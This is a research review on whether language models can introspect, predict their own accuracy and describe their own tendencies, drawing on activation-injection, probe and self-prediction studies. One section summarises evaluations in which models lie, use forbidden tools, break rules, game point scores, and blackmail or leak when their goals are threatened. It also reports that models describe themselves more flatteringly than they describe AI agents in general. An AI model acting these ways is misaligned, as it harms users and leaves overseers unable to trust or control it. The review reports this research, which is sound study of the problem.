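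In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected "bread" into its activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting it after the reply did not have this effect. The text was the same each time, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. This is probably the best behavioral evidence for the defenders, because the model used internal information for a task that could matter in practice. But Lindsey notes that a simple check of the output against the model's earlier predictions could produce the same result.

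In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from stored traces of earlier processing. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. Giving the model accurate information about how such introspection could work raised the detection rate to 39.9%. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the injection can affect the output without the model recognizing it as a fact about itself.

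*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, offers the most detailed defense. It traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage process. Some internal features, which the researchers call gates, normally push the model toward answering "no". After an injection, many other features respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' injected levels into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

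This process is more than a general bias toward "yes". The features that respond to the disturbance differ from concept to concept, and for 23% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected a push from one concept toward the other in either direction. Those two pushes are opposite, so a single direction that meant "yes" could not explain both detections. The model also continued to detect injections when the prompt penalized it for mentioning any concept, so its reports were not just a way to bring up the concept.

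The ability to detect injections appears to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, supervised fine-tuning did not help, but preference training with DPO brought false reports close to zero while the model still detected some injections. Further experiments showed that the improvement depended on comparing better replies with worse ones, since training on the better replies alone did not work.

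These findings answer the objection that detection is an artifact of the prompt. They don't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, because features that suppress a default "no" could be an elaborate version of the smoke alarm. They also don't show that a model can monitor its own knowledge. Models don't encounter injections in ordinary use, and a routine failure, such as not recalling a birthday, may not cause any comparable disturbance. Macar and colleagues say the mechanism may not extend to other kinds of introspection.

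### Four tests

For claims about confidence, the question can be broken into four tests, each of which rules out a different shortcut.

One test is whether the model predicts which questions it will answer correctly better than an informed outsider does. The outsider should be about as capable as the model and have the same questions and a record of the model's past results. Without that record, the model could win merely because it learned in training which topics it gets wrong. If the outsider does equally well, the test gives no evidence that the model has privileged access to its own knowledge, however well calibrated it is. Even if the model does better, the reason may be that it resembles itself more closely than any outsider does. It may find the same questions confusing when it predicts as when it answers, without examining its own knowledge.

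*Does it carry over to new subjects?* A model may have learned that it does badly on birthdays and well on capital cities, but that won't help it judge its answers in chemistry. If its self-assessment fails on a new subject, that suggests training only taught it which topics it does well or badly on. Success is harder to interpret, because the model could be recognizing things that make questions difficult in many subjects, such as rare names and long calculations. The outsider should therefore be tested on the new subject too, with no more preparation than the model had.

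*Does confidence change when the model changes?* Suppose developers teach a model one obscure birthday. The question looks the same as before, so a judgment based on its appearance would stay at low confidence, and an outsider's old records would be out of date. If the model's confidence rises for that birthday and not for similar ones, it must be responding to something about its present state. This may happen without an inner monitor, because one date could simply have become far more likely than the others as the model starts to produce an answer.

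Behavior alone can't show whether a model's self-reports come from a process that represents its own states, because a process that only reacts to associated cues can produce identical reports. Singh and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for a signal with three properties. First, the signal should respond across all the conditions it supposedly represents. Second, other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer. Third, it should follow the condition itself when researchers separate that condition from its usual cues.

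To test whether a model can tell which birthdays it knows, researchers would need to separate recall of the date from familiarity with the name. They could choose famous people whose birthdays the model has never learned and obscure people whose birthdays it has. A signal that was high for the famous people would be tracking familiarity. A signal that was high only when the model could recall the date, and that also worked for chemical formulas and the plots of novels, would be better evidence that the model represents its own success at remembering. A developer who only wants to know which answers to trust could skip this test, but a claim that the model is examining itself depends on it.

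## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict its own accuracy?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what trained confidence is based on and whether it carries over to new subjects. They trained ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict how well they would answer multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models on topics left out of training.

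The questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and computer-generated arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in four-option and ten-option versions, for a total of five datasets. For academic subjects, the models trained on topics such as biology, law and physics, and were tested on history, philosophy and computer science. The training and test questions differed much less in arithmetic. The test used only multiplication by a single digit, while the training included single-digit addition and subtraction as well as multiplication by larger numbers.

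The models answered without a chain of thought, so one pass through the network gave the probability of every option. Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. To predict this accuracy, they copied the model, added a small set of adjustable parameters and a probe at the end of the network, and minimized the squared error between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The copy received the question and the options before any answer existed. This training left the copy unable to answer questions, so it predicted the original model's accuracy rather than its own.

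Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. On the held-out topics, these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the estimates came from a probe, and the correlation was 0.73. Part of that rise may come from the switch to a probe rather than from the training. A probe trained on the unmodified model would have shown how much of the information the model already had.

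### Accuracy and output consistency

The researchers also measured output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's answers to one question are on a single option. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$ and there are $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the model divides its probability evenly, which gives a consistency of 0. Putting all the probability on one option gives 1. The formula makes no reference to which option is right. In these examples with four options, the right answer is always A:

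| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, $H$ is 0.168 and $\log 4$ is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.121, or 0.88. A model with these probabilities would give the same wrong answer 97 times out of 100.

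Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence could follow either the model's consistency or its accuracy. On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right and lower where its answers varied, but it was also high on many questions the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, and it was low even when the model strongly favored a wrong option.

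The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On academic and medical questions, the correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher.

To find out whether arithmetic itself was the reason, the researchers tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic gave confidence that followed consistency on academic and medical questions, and models trained on those questions did so on every dataset, including arithmetic. The result depended on how close a question was to the training data. The researchers measured the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to the 100 most similar training questions, and confidence moved away from accuracy and toward consistency as that distance grew.

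The models also learned to follow consistency early in training. They later learned to predict accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical questions they had trained on, but this skill did not generalize to the held-out topics.

### First-person and third-person readings

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as a first-person form of metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking, because the model detects a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because the model learns from its record how well it does on particular topics, as an outside observer could.

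However, knowledge about topics can't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the test questions belonged to one category, easy multiplication, on which Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 45% accuracy. A forecaster that knew only this average would give every question the same confidence, so its confidence would not correlate with accuracy. To reach a correlation of 0.99, it would have to distinguish one multiplication from another.

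The copy may have learned which numbers tend to cause errors, but it may also have learned to multiply from its 108,000 arithmetic training questions. Its training target was the probability of the right option, so a copy that could work out the right option and tell which one the original favored would predict it very well. In that case, the improvement would be in arithmetic rather than self-knowledge. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

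The first-person reading faces a simpler worry. The network computes its option probabilities from its final activations, so a probe placed there might just pick up their concentration. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on the four-option tests:

| Confidence compared with | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
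|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, medicine | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Consistency, medicine | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Consistency, arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Consistency tracking persisted after the move, but most of the special accuracy on arithmetic disappeared. So the signal for consistency does not depend on the last layers. Yax and colleagues did not test whether one model could learn to predict another's consistency, so the signal could still be available to outsiders. Ghosh and colleagues had found that a classifier given only the words of a question often predicted disagreement among a model's answers as well as an early probe did.

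### Why confidence falls back on consistency

Following something like consistency is the best a forecaster can do if its only evidence is the model's own option probabilities. Suppose those probabilities are calibrated, so that an option with probability $p_i$ is right with frequency $p_i$. When option $i$ is right, the model's accuracy is $p_i$. The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\sum_i p_i\times p_i=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

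This is also a measure of concentration. It equals 0.94 in the first two rows of the table of examples, although the accuracy is 0.97 in one and 0.01 in the other. It can't fall below $1/M$, which is 0.25 with four options. That floor also holds for an overconfident model if the options it favors more are right more often. Yax and colleagues found such a floor on the medical test, where Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never went below 25%, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. To predict an accuracy of 0.01, the forecaster would need evidence that the favored option was wrong, and a model that could use this evidence when answering would have favored another option.

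Yax and colleagues give a similar explanation in words. A model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in their perceptions also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. Caziot and Mamassian, though, defined self-consistency as the chance of giving the same answer again.

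They also argue, more generally, that a finite system may be unable to represent all the limits of its own knowledge. If a system has $n$ bits of storage and uses $m$ of them to hold knowledge, a complete description of its limits has to fit in the other $n-m$ bits, yet must cover all $n$, including the description itself. They compare this to a map that has to contain a complete drawing of itself.

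This argument, which they present as informal, does not rule out a compact rule. It assumes that describing what a system knows takes about as much space as the knowledge itself, but a description often takes far less. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, and one sentence can state exactly which products it contains. A description can also include itself, since programmers have written short programs that print their own complete code. A system that can search its memory may not need a description, just as a person can check whether a name is in a phone book by looking it up, without a list of the missing names.

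The argument has more force if the boundary follows no pattern. Suppose a model holds a million beliefs and a random 1% of them are false. No short rule picks out the false ones, but a compressed list of them would take only about

$$10^6\times\left(-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\right)\approx 81{,}000\text{ bits},$$

or 10 kilobytes. A model with billions of parameters has room for that. Its difficulty is that it has no evidence from which to draw up the list, which is the problem that Yax and colleagues' argument about beliefs and truth identifies.

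### Can an outsider predict accuracy as well?

If a model's trained confidence draws on private information, another predictor given the same questions and records should be worse at predicting whether the model will answer correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested a very weak predictor of Llama 3 8B's accuracy. They used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Llama, and a classifier that predicted from the encoder's representation of each question whether Llama would answer it correctly. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

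Such a small encoder stores few facts, so it must have relied mainly on cues in the questions. The domain was one cue, because Llama was much better in some domains than in others. The format was another, because a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck than an open one. Some answer keys were also incomplete. One dataset accepted only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field and marked his other fields wrong, so a classifier could learn to predict "errors" on questions of that form.

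On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a probe on Llama's own activations had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the small encoder. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different domains, the probe fell to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58. Much of the probe's success had come from cues that failed in new domains, but its lead over the encoder roughly doubled.

This lead, which Seo and colleagues treat as the model's self-awareness, is better seen as a generous estimate of it. An outsider who knew more about the world could recognize that a person is obscure or that a fact rarely appears in print, which might narrow the gap.

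They also prompted Llama to answer in one word and measured how much probability it assigned to its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel questions, this score had an AUROC of only 0.69, far below that of the probe, which uses thousands of the model's internal values. When the training and test domains were separate, the score reached 0.73 and beat the probe. This supports Yax and colleagues' finding about what carries over to new domains.

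In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used much stronger outside models. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that Llama had no special knowledge of itself. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been equally accurate. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether either model had any useful information.

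When the predictors were also given Llama's answer, Qwen predicted more accurately than Llama whether it was correct. Qwen was also better at judging its own answers, probably because it had learned more of the facts.

Their main proposal is a generalized correctness model, which learns from the graded answers of many models. They trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, each labeled with the model's name, and compared it with predictors trained on only one model's answers. The table shows AUROC on MMLU.

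| Model whose answers are judged | Trained on its record alone | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini, not among the eight | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, not among the eight | 0.876 | 0.877 |

In the first row, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better after training on records from eight models than after training only on its own. This shows that other models' records are useful, but not that another model can judge Qwen3-8B's answers better than Qwen3-8B can, since Qwen3-8B was the predictor both times. The generalized version, trained on all eight models' records, also had about eight times as many examples in total.

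More importantly, these predictors read the whole answer, about 200 tokens on average, and could check it against their own knowledge. Adding only the chosen option to the question raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the generalized predictor and 4 for the single-model predictor. Much of what they learned was how to grade an answer. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which answers to trust, although the records describe fixed models and can go out of date when a model keeps training.

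The generalized predictor transferred only partly to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it ranked right answers above wrong ones on TriviaQA just as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.90 for both), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105, compared with 0.023). Adjusting its confidence values with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced ECE to 0.031 and left AUROC unchanged.

### Questions on which models disagree

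Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide private information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three factual datasets and two math datasets. For each target model, they trained one probe on that model's own activations and others on the activations of its peers and of an embedding model, which turns text into numerical representations. Every probe had to predict from the question whether the target model would answer correctly.

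On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no clear advantage over other models' activations in predicting its accuracy. On factual questions, only Gemma's activations predicted its own accuracy noticeably better than its peers' activations did. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' accuracy, so its advantage could have come from better representations of the questions.

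But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of math problems. Suppose Gemma's activations contained a perfect signal of Gemma's own success and nothing about Llama. A probe that read this signal would still predict Llama's result correctly on about 80 of 100 factual questions, missing only those where the two models differ. A probe that read a weak but real signal about Llama from Llama's own activations could easily do worse.

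Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only where the two models disagreed. Training on those questions alone would have spoiled the test, because one model's success would always mean the other's failure, and a probe could have simply reversed the peer's signal.

With this restriction, each model's own activations gave a significant advantage on all three factual datasets, about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. A further test added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the outside models, and the three original models' advantages were only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. Significant advantages remained on two of the factual datasets, but only one of the four models had one on the third, Mintaka.

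The published differences and percentages also imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers, which is close to chance. Some of their advantage must come from the outside probes being misled by signals about their own models, which point the wrong way when the models disagree. The experiment is good evidence that activations hold information specific to each model, but the amount it finds is very small.

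Math showed no advantage, even where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, the outside probes were often better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a math problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent. Timing could also explain the result. The models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before giving a math answer, but the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the errors happened. On factual questions, the models answered almost immediately.

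The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from roughly the tenth to fifteenth layer onward, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. But when the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of what any probe detects may therefore be the model's familiarity with the people and things in the question. That familiarity can be information only the model has, even if it doesn't show whether the model can recall the answer.

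### Signals for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals of familiarity in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got none right. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, to look for features that responded only to known names or only to unknown ones.

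They found such features in the middle layers, and the best ones worked for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version decline nearly every question, even about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who did not exist.

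The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning used a distinction already present in the base model. They also found that strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the network attend less to the name, which interferes with extracting facts about it.

These signals had much less influence on what the model reported about itself. Gemma leaned toward "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, and adjusting the features shifted its answer only slightly. So a model can have an internal signal that controls whether it declines to answer and still describe its own knowledge inaccurately.

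Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude. Declining to answer is the default, and features that respond to known names suppress it. If a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model can't recall the relevant fact, the model may make something up. Koriat's work on familiarity showed that people can make the same mistake.

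Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal more closely tied to whether a particular answer is correct. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature is therefore a more specific sign of missing knowledge than name familiarity, but it still misses many errors.

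### Confident errors that look like recall

Whether a probe can detect an error may depend on how the error arose. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) compares two cases. A model asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born may have no information about her and produce "Portland". A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because his name and that city often appear together. The second answer is also wrong, but it draws on a real association that would correctly answer another question, such as where Obama worked.

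The researchers sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

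The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Their sorting method partly explains the sharp contrast, because it counts an error as associated only if it depends on the name at least as strongly as a typical right answer does. Attention to the name would therefore be expected to fail at telling the two apart. But the method did not use the activations at the last token or the answer's probability to define the groups, and these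 measures also did much worse on associated errors. The activations still distinguish associated errors from correct recall to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69.

Training the model to decline had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined questions that led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%), so it could not tell these two groups apart. Training on associated errors instead raised the share of them it declined to only 33%.

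A threshold on confidence should therefore catch invented facts about obscure people much more often than plausible mistakes about famous ones. For the most popular third of the subjects, Llama's answers were 52% right, 34% unassociated errors and 14% associated errors. A filter that removed every unassociated error would leave 66 of every 100 answers, and 14 of those, or about one in five, would still be wrong.

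In Cheang and colleagues' tests, detectors based on agreement among samples also performed poorly on associated errors. The researchers recommend checking answers against outside sources. Yax and colleagues' arithmetic results suggest another option, since the trained forecaster gave low confidence to consistent errors. But it had seen many graded examples of very similar questions. A developer who wants the same protection in medicine would need graded answers to questions like those patients and doctors ask.

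## Does training a model to predict its own behavior teach it about itself?

To predict whether it will answer a question correctly, a model needs information about the world as well as about itself. Predicting its own behavior is a cleaner test of self-knowledge. If a model predicts that it will answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, the prediction is correct as long as the model then answers "Lyon".

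Most of the later debate is about an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model hypothetical questions about its own output, such as what the second character would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they gave the model the prompt alone and checked whether its prediction matched. Other questions asked whether it would continue a number sequence with an even number, or pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt. The model had to answer without writing a chain of thought.

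### Each model predicts itself best

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The test prompts came from datasets left out of training, but the questions covered the same properties of the model's behavior.

GPT-4o could have achieved this by learning patterns that any observer could find in examples of its behavior. So Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behavior, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behavior using the same number and mix of examples. They also trained Llama to predict GPT-4o's behavior.

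| Model whose behavior is predicted | Llama's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than another model did, so a difference in general capability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behavior leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage was less than one percentage point for GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested.

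The models also got better at predicting how likely their answers were, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer, without its probability. When Llama continued lists of animals, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities for the second letter of its answer from 23.0 to 8.7. Cross-prediction training reduced the gap only to 21.3.

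Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, even though it had not been trained on hypothetical questions about the new behavior. If it had only memorized its old behavior, its predictions would have matched the old behavior more often than the new.

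The advantage was narrow. When models predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama learned to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o was slightly more accurate at predicting this about Llama, at 76.5%. On a broader set of self-knowledge tests, the trained models improved consistently only on a task that closely resembled their training.

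### Running the computation and reporting the result

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation, in which the model computes its completion of the sentence, "Fuji", partway through the network, and later layers extract the "u". This would explain the failures, because a model can compute a one-word answer in a single forward pass (the run of the network that normally produces one token) but not a whole movie review.

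Singh and colleagues point out that if that is the mechanism, the result shows privileged access but not second-order computation. Lindsey similarly interprets the evidence as showing that a model predicts itself better because it can use its own learned abstractions, which does not require explicit awareness of how it processes things.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further doubt that such an advantage could reflect differences between two models' training data or learning biases. Testing with a near-copy of Llama as the outsider would show how much of the 17-point advantage comes from such differences.

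Anyone who can send Llama the prompt can read the second character from its response, which takes about the same amount of compute and is far more accurate than Llama's predictions, which were right 48.5% of the time. The result therefore doesn't meet Song and colleagues' definition of introspection. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their tasks have no practical use.

### Habits and preferences that nobody described to the model

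Self-simulation can reveal what a model would output, but not why. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to the causes by fine-tuning models on examples of a habit without naming it, then asking the models to describe themselves. In one setting, every example showed a gamble chosen over a smaller guaranteed reward, and the model then had to say whether it preferred risk or safety.

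Such a model can't be repeating a description of its habit from its training data, because the data didn't include one, and nothing in the conversation reveals the habit. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training a model to take risks might also train it to call itself risk-seeking, without any introspection.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, makes that explanation plausible. They reran three of Betley's settings and found that adding one fixed vector to the activations produced accurate self-descriptions about as often as fine-tuning a single layer did. The descriptions were accurate every time for risky choices and 87% of the time for a habit of writing insecure code, even though the vector had been optimized only to reproduce the fine-tuning examples.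 A general push toward "risk" could thus affect both the model's choices and the word it uses for itself. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, which is further evidence against a general ability to describe habits.

Plunkett and colleagues made the habit much harder to guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of purchase or choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each had five randomly drawn weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height and natural light, and always chose the option with the higher total

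$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's normalized value on attribute $i$. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
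| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training to report other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. The near-zero correlations in the top row confirm this. The models also could not infer the weights from choices visible in the conversation. Training them to report weights also improved their reports for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught them (from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o), though common sense could explain some of the accuracy for those characters.

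The experiment didn't compare a model's reports about itself with an outsider's reports about it. The prompt asked the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, so it may have learned facts about Macbeth, as a salesperson with his purchase history would. Both models trained on the same 5,000 choices, so comparing GPT-4o mini's reports with the weights that actually guided GPT-4o's choices would have been an easy test. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting.

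### Predicting what would change an answer

Later studies again included an outsider and examined a more useful question, whether changing the prompt would change the model's behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd behavior in real conversations and test its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

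Models trained on thousands of such experiments became much better at predicting which edits would matter, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on records of themselves and of the other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The trained models also only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation. A larger model might do better, since both models in this comparison are small and GPT-3.5 also showed almost no advantage in Binder's experiment.

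*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using reinforcement learning. Training improved self-prediction in three open model families, with some transfer to new tasks, but the gains did not consistently depend on privileged access. The paper also found that strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behavior. GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer to a grade-school math problem would stay the same after a short misleading statement was added, but the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts.

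### Taking the self out of the question

The broadest test so far comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. Instead of one answer, they asked models to predict how often they would do something across many situations. Their nine evaluations measured:

- bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy in different academic subjects
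- giving in when a user disputes a right answer
- choosing an answer believed to be wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules as a customer-service agent
- handing airline customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction when a model's goals are under threat

The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each evaluation had several conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to users, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the model had to predict in which subjects it gave in more often. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with measured rates.

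They also asked each question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model's answers draw on self-knowledge, this change should make them less accurate predictions of its own behavior.

| Information given | Question about the model itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Another predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10, other models' answers about themselves |
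| The model's own record in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28, a separate model given the same record |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35, other models' answers about themselves |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the generic question worked about as well as the one about the model itself. The figure of 0.35 somewhat exaggerates the advantage of other models' answers, because averaging several models' predictions cancels out noise. A fairer comparison scores each model's item-by-item answers against every model's behavior. These answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models.

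Perhaps the models behaved so similarly that there was little individual behavior to know about. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that was specific to each model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy by subject, but it reached about 0.97 on the airline evaluations. Failure there is more telling, although some of that variation may be impossible for any model to report.

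Naming the model did make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the situation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate to be higher than that of AI agents in general.

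Larger models did not show detectably better self-knowledge. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation for frontier models' self-reports was 0.02 higher than for the smaller models' (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). This interval does not rule out a moderate improvement.

The scoring also gives no credit to a model that says it would never blackmail anyone and never does, though users would value that accuracy. Several frontier models never misbehaved in some evaluations, and Blandfort and Pawar dropped those cases because there were no differences between conditions to predict. Models did poorly at identifying which conditions make them misbehave more or less, but the results don't test whether a flat denial is true.

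### The fixed-point problem

If a model doesn't know its own tendencies, developers could try to teach it about them. But a model's self-knowledge and behavior depend on the same parameters, so teaching it about its behavior can change that behavior.

Suppose a model gives in to 40% of users who dispute a correct answer, and its developers train it to report that rate. The training also lowers the rate to 25%. When asked how often it gives in, the model still answers 40%, which matches its training data but overstates its current rate by 15 percentage points.

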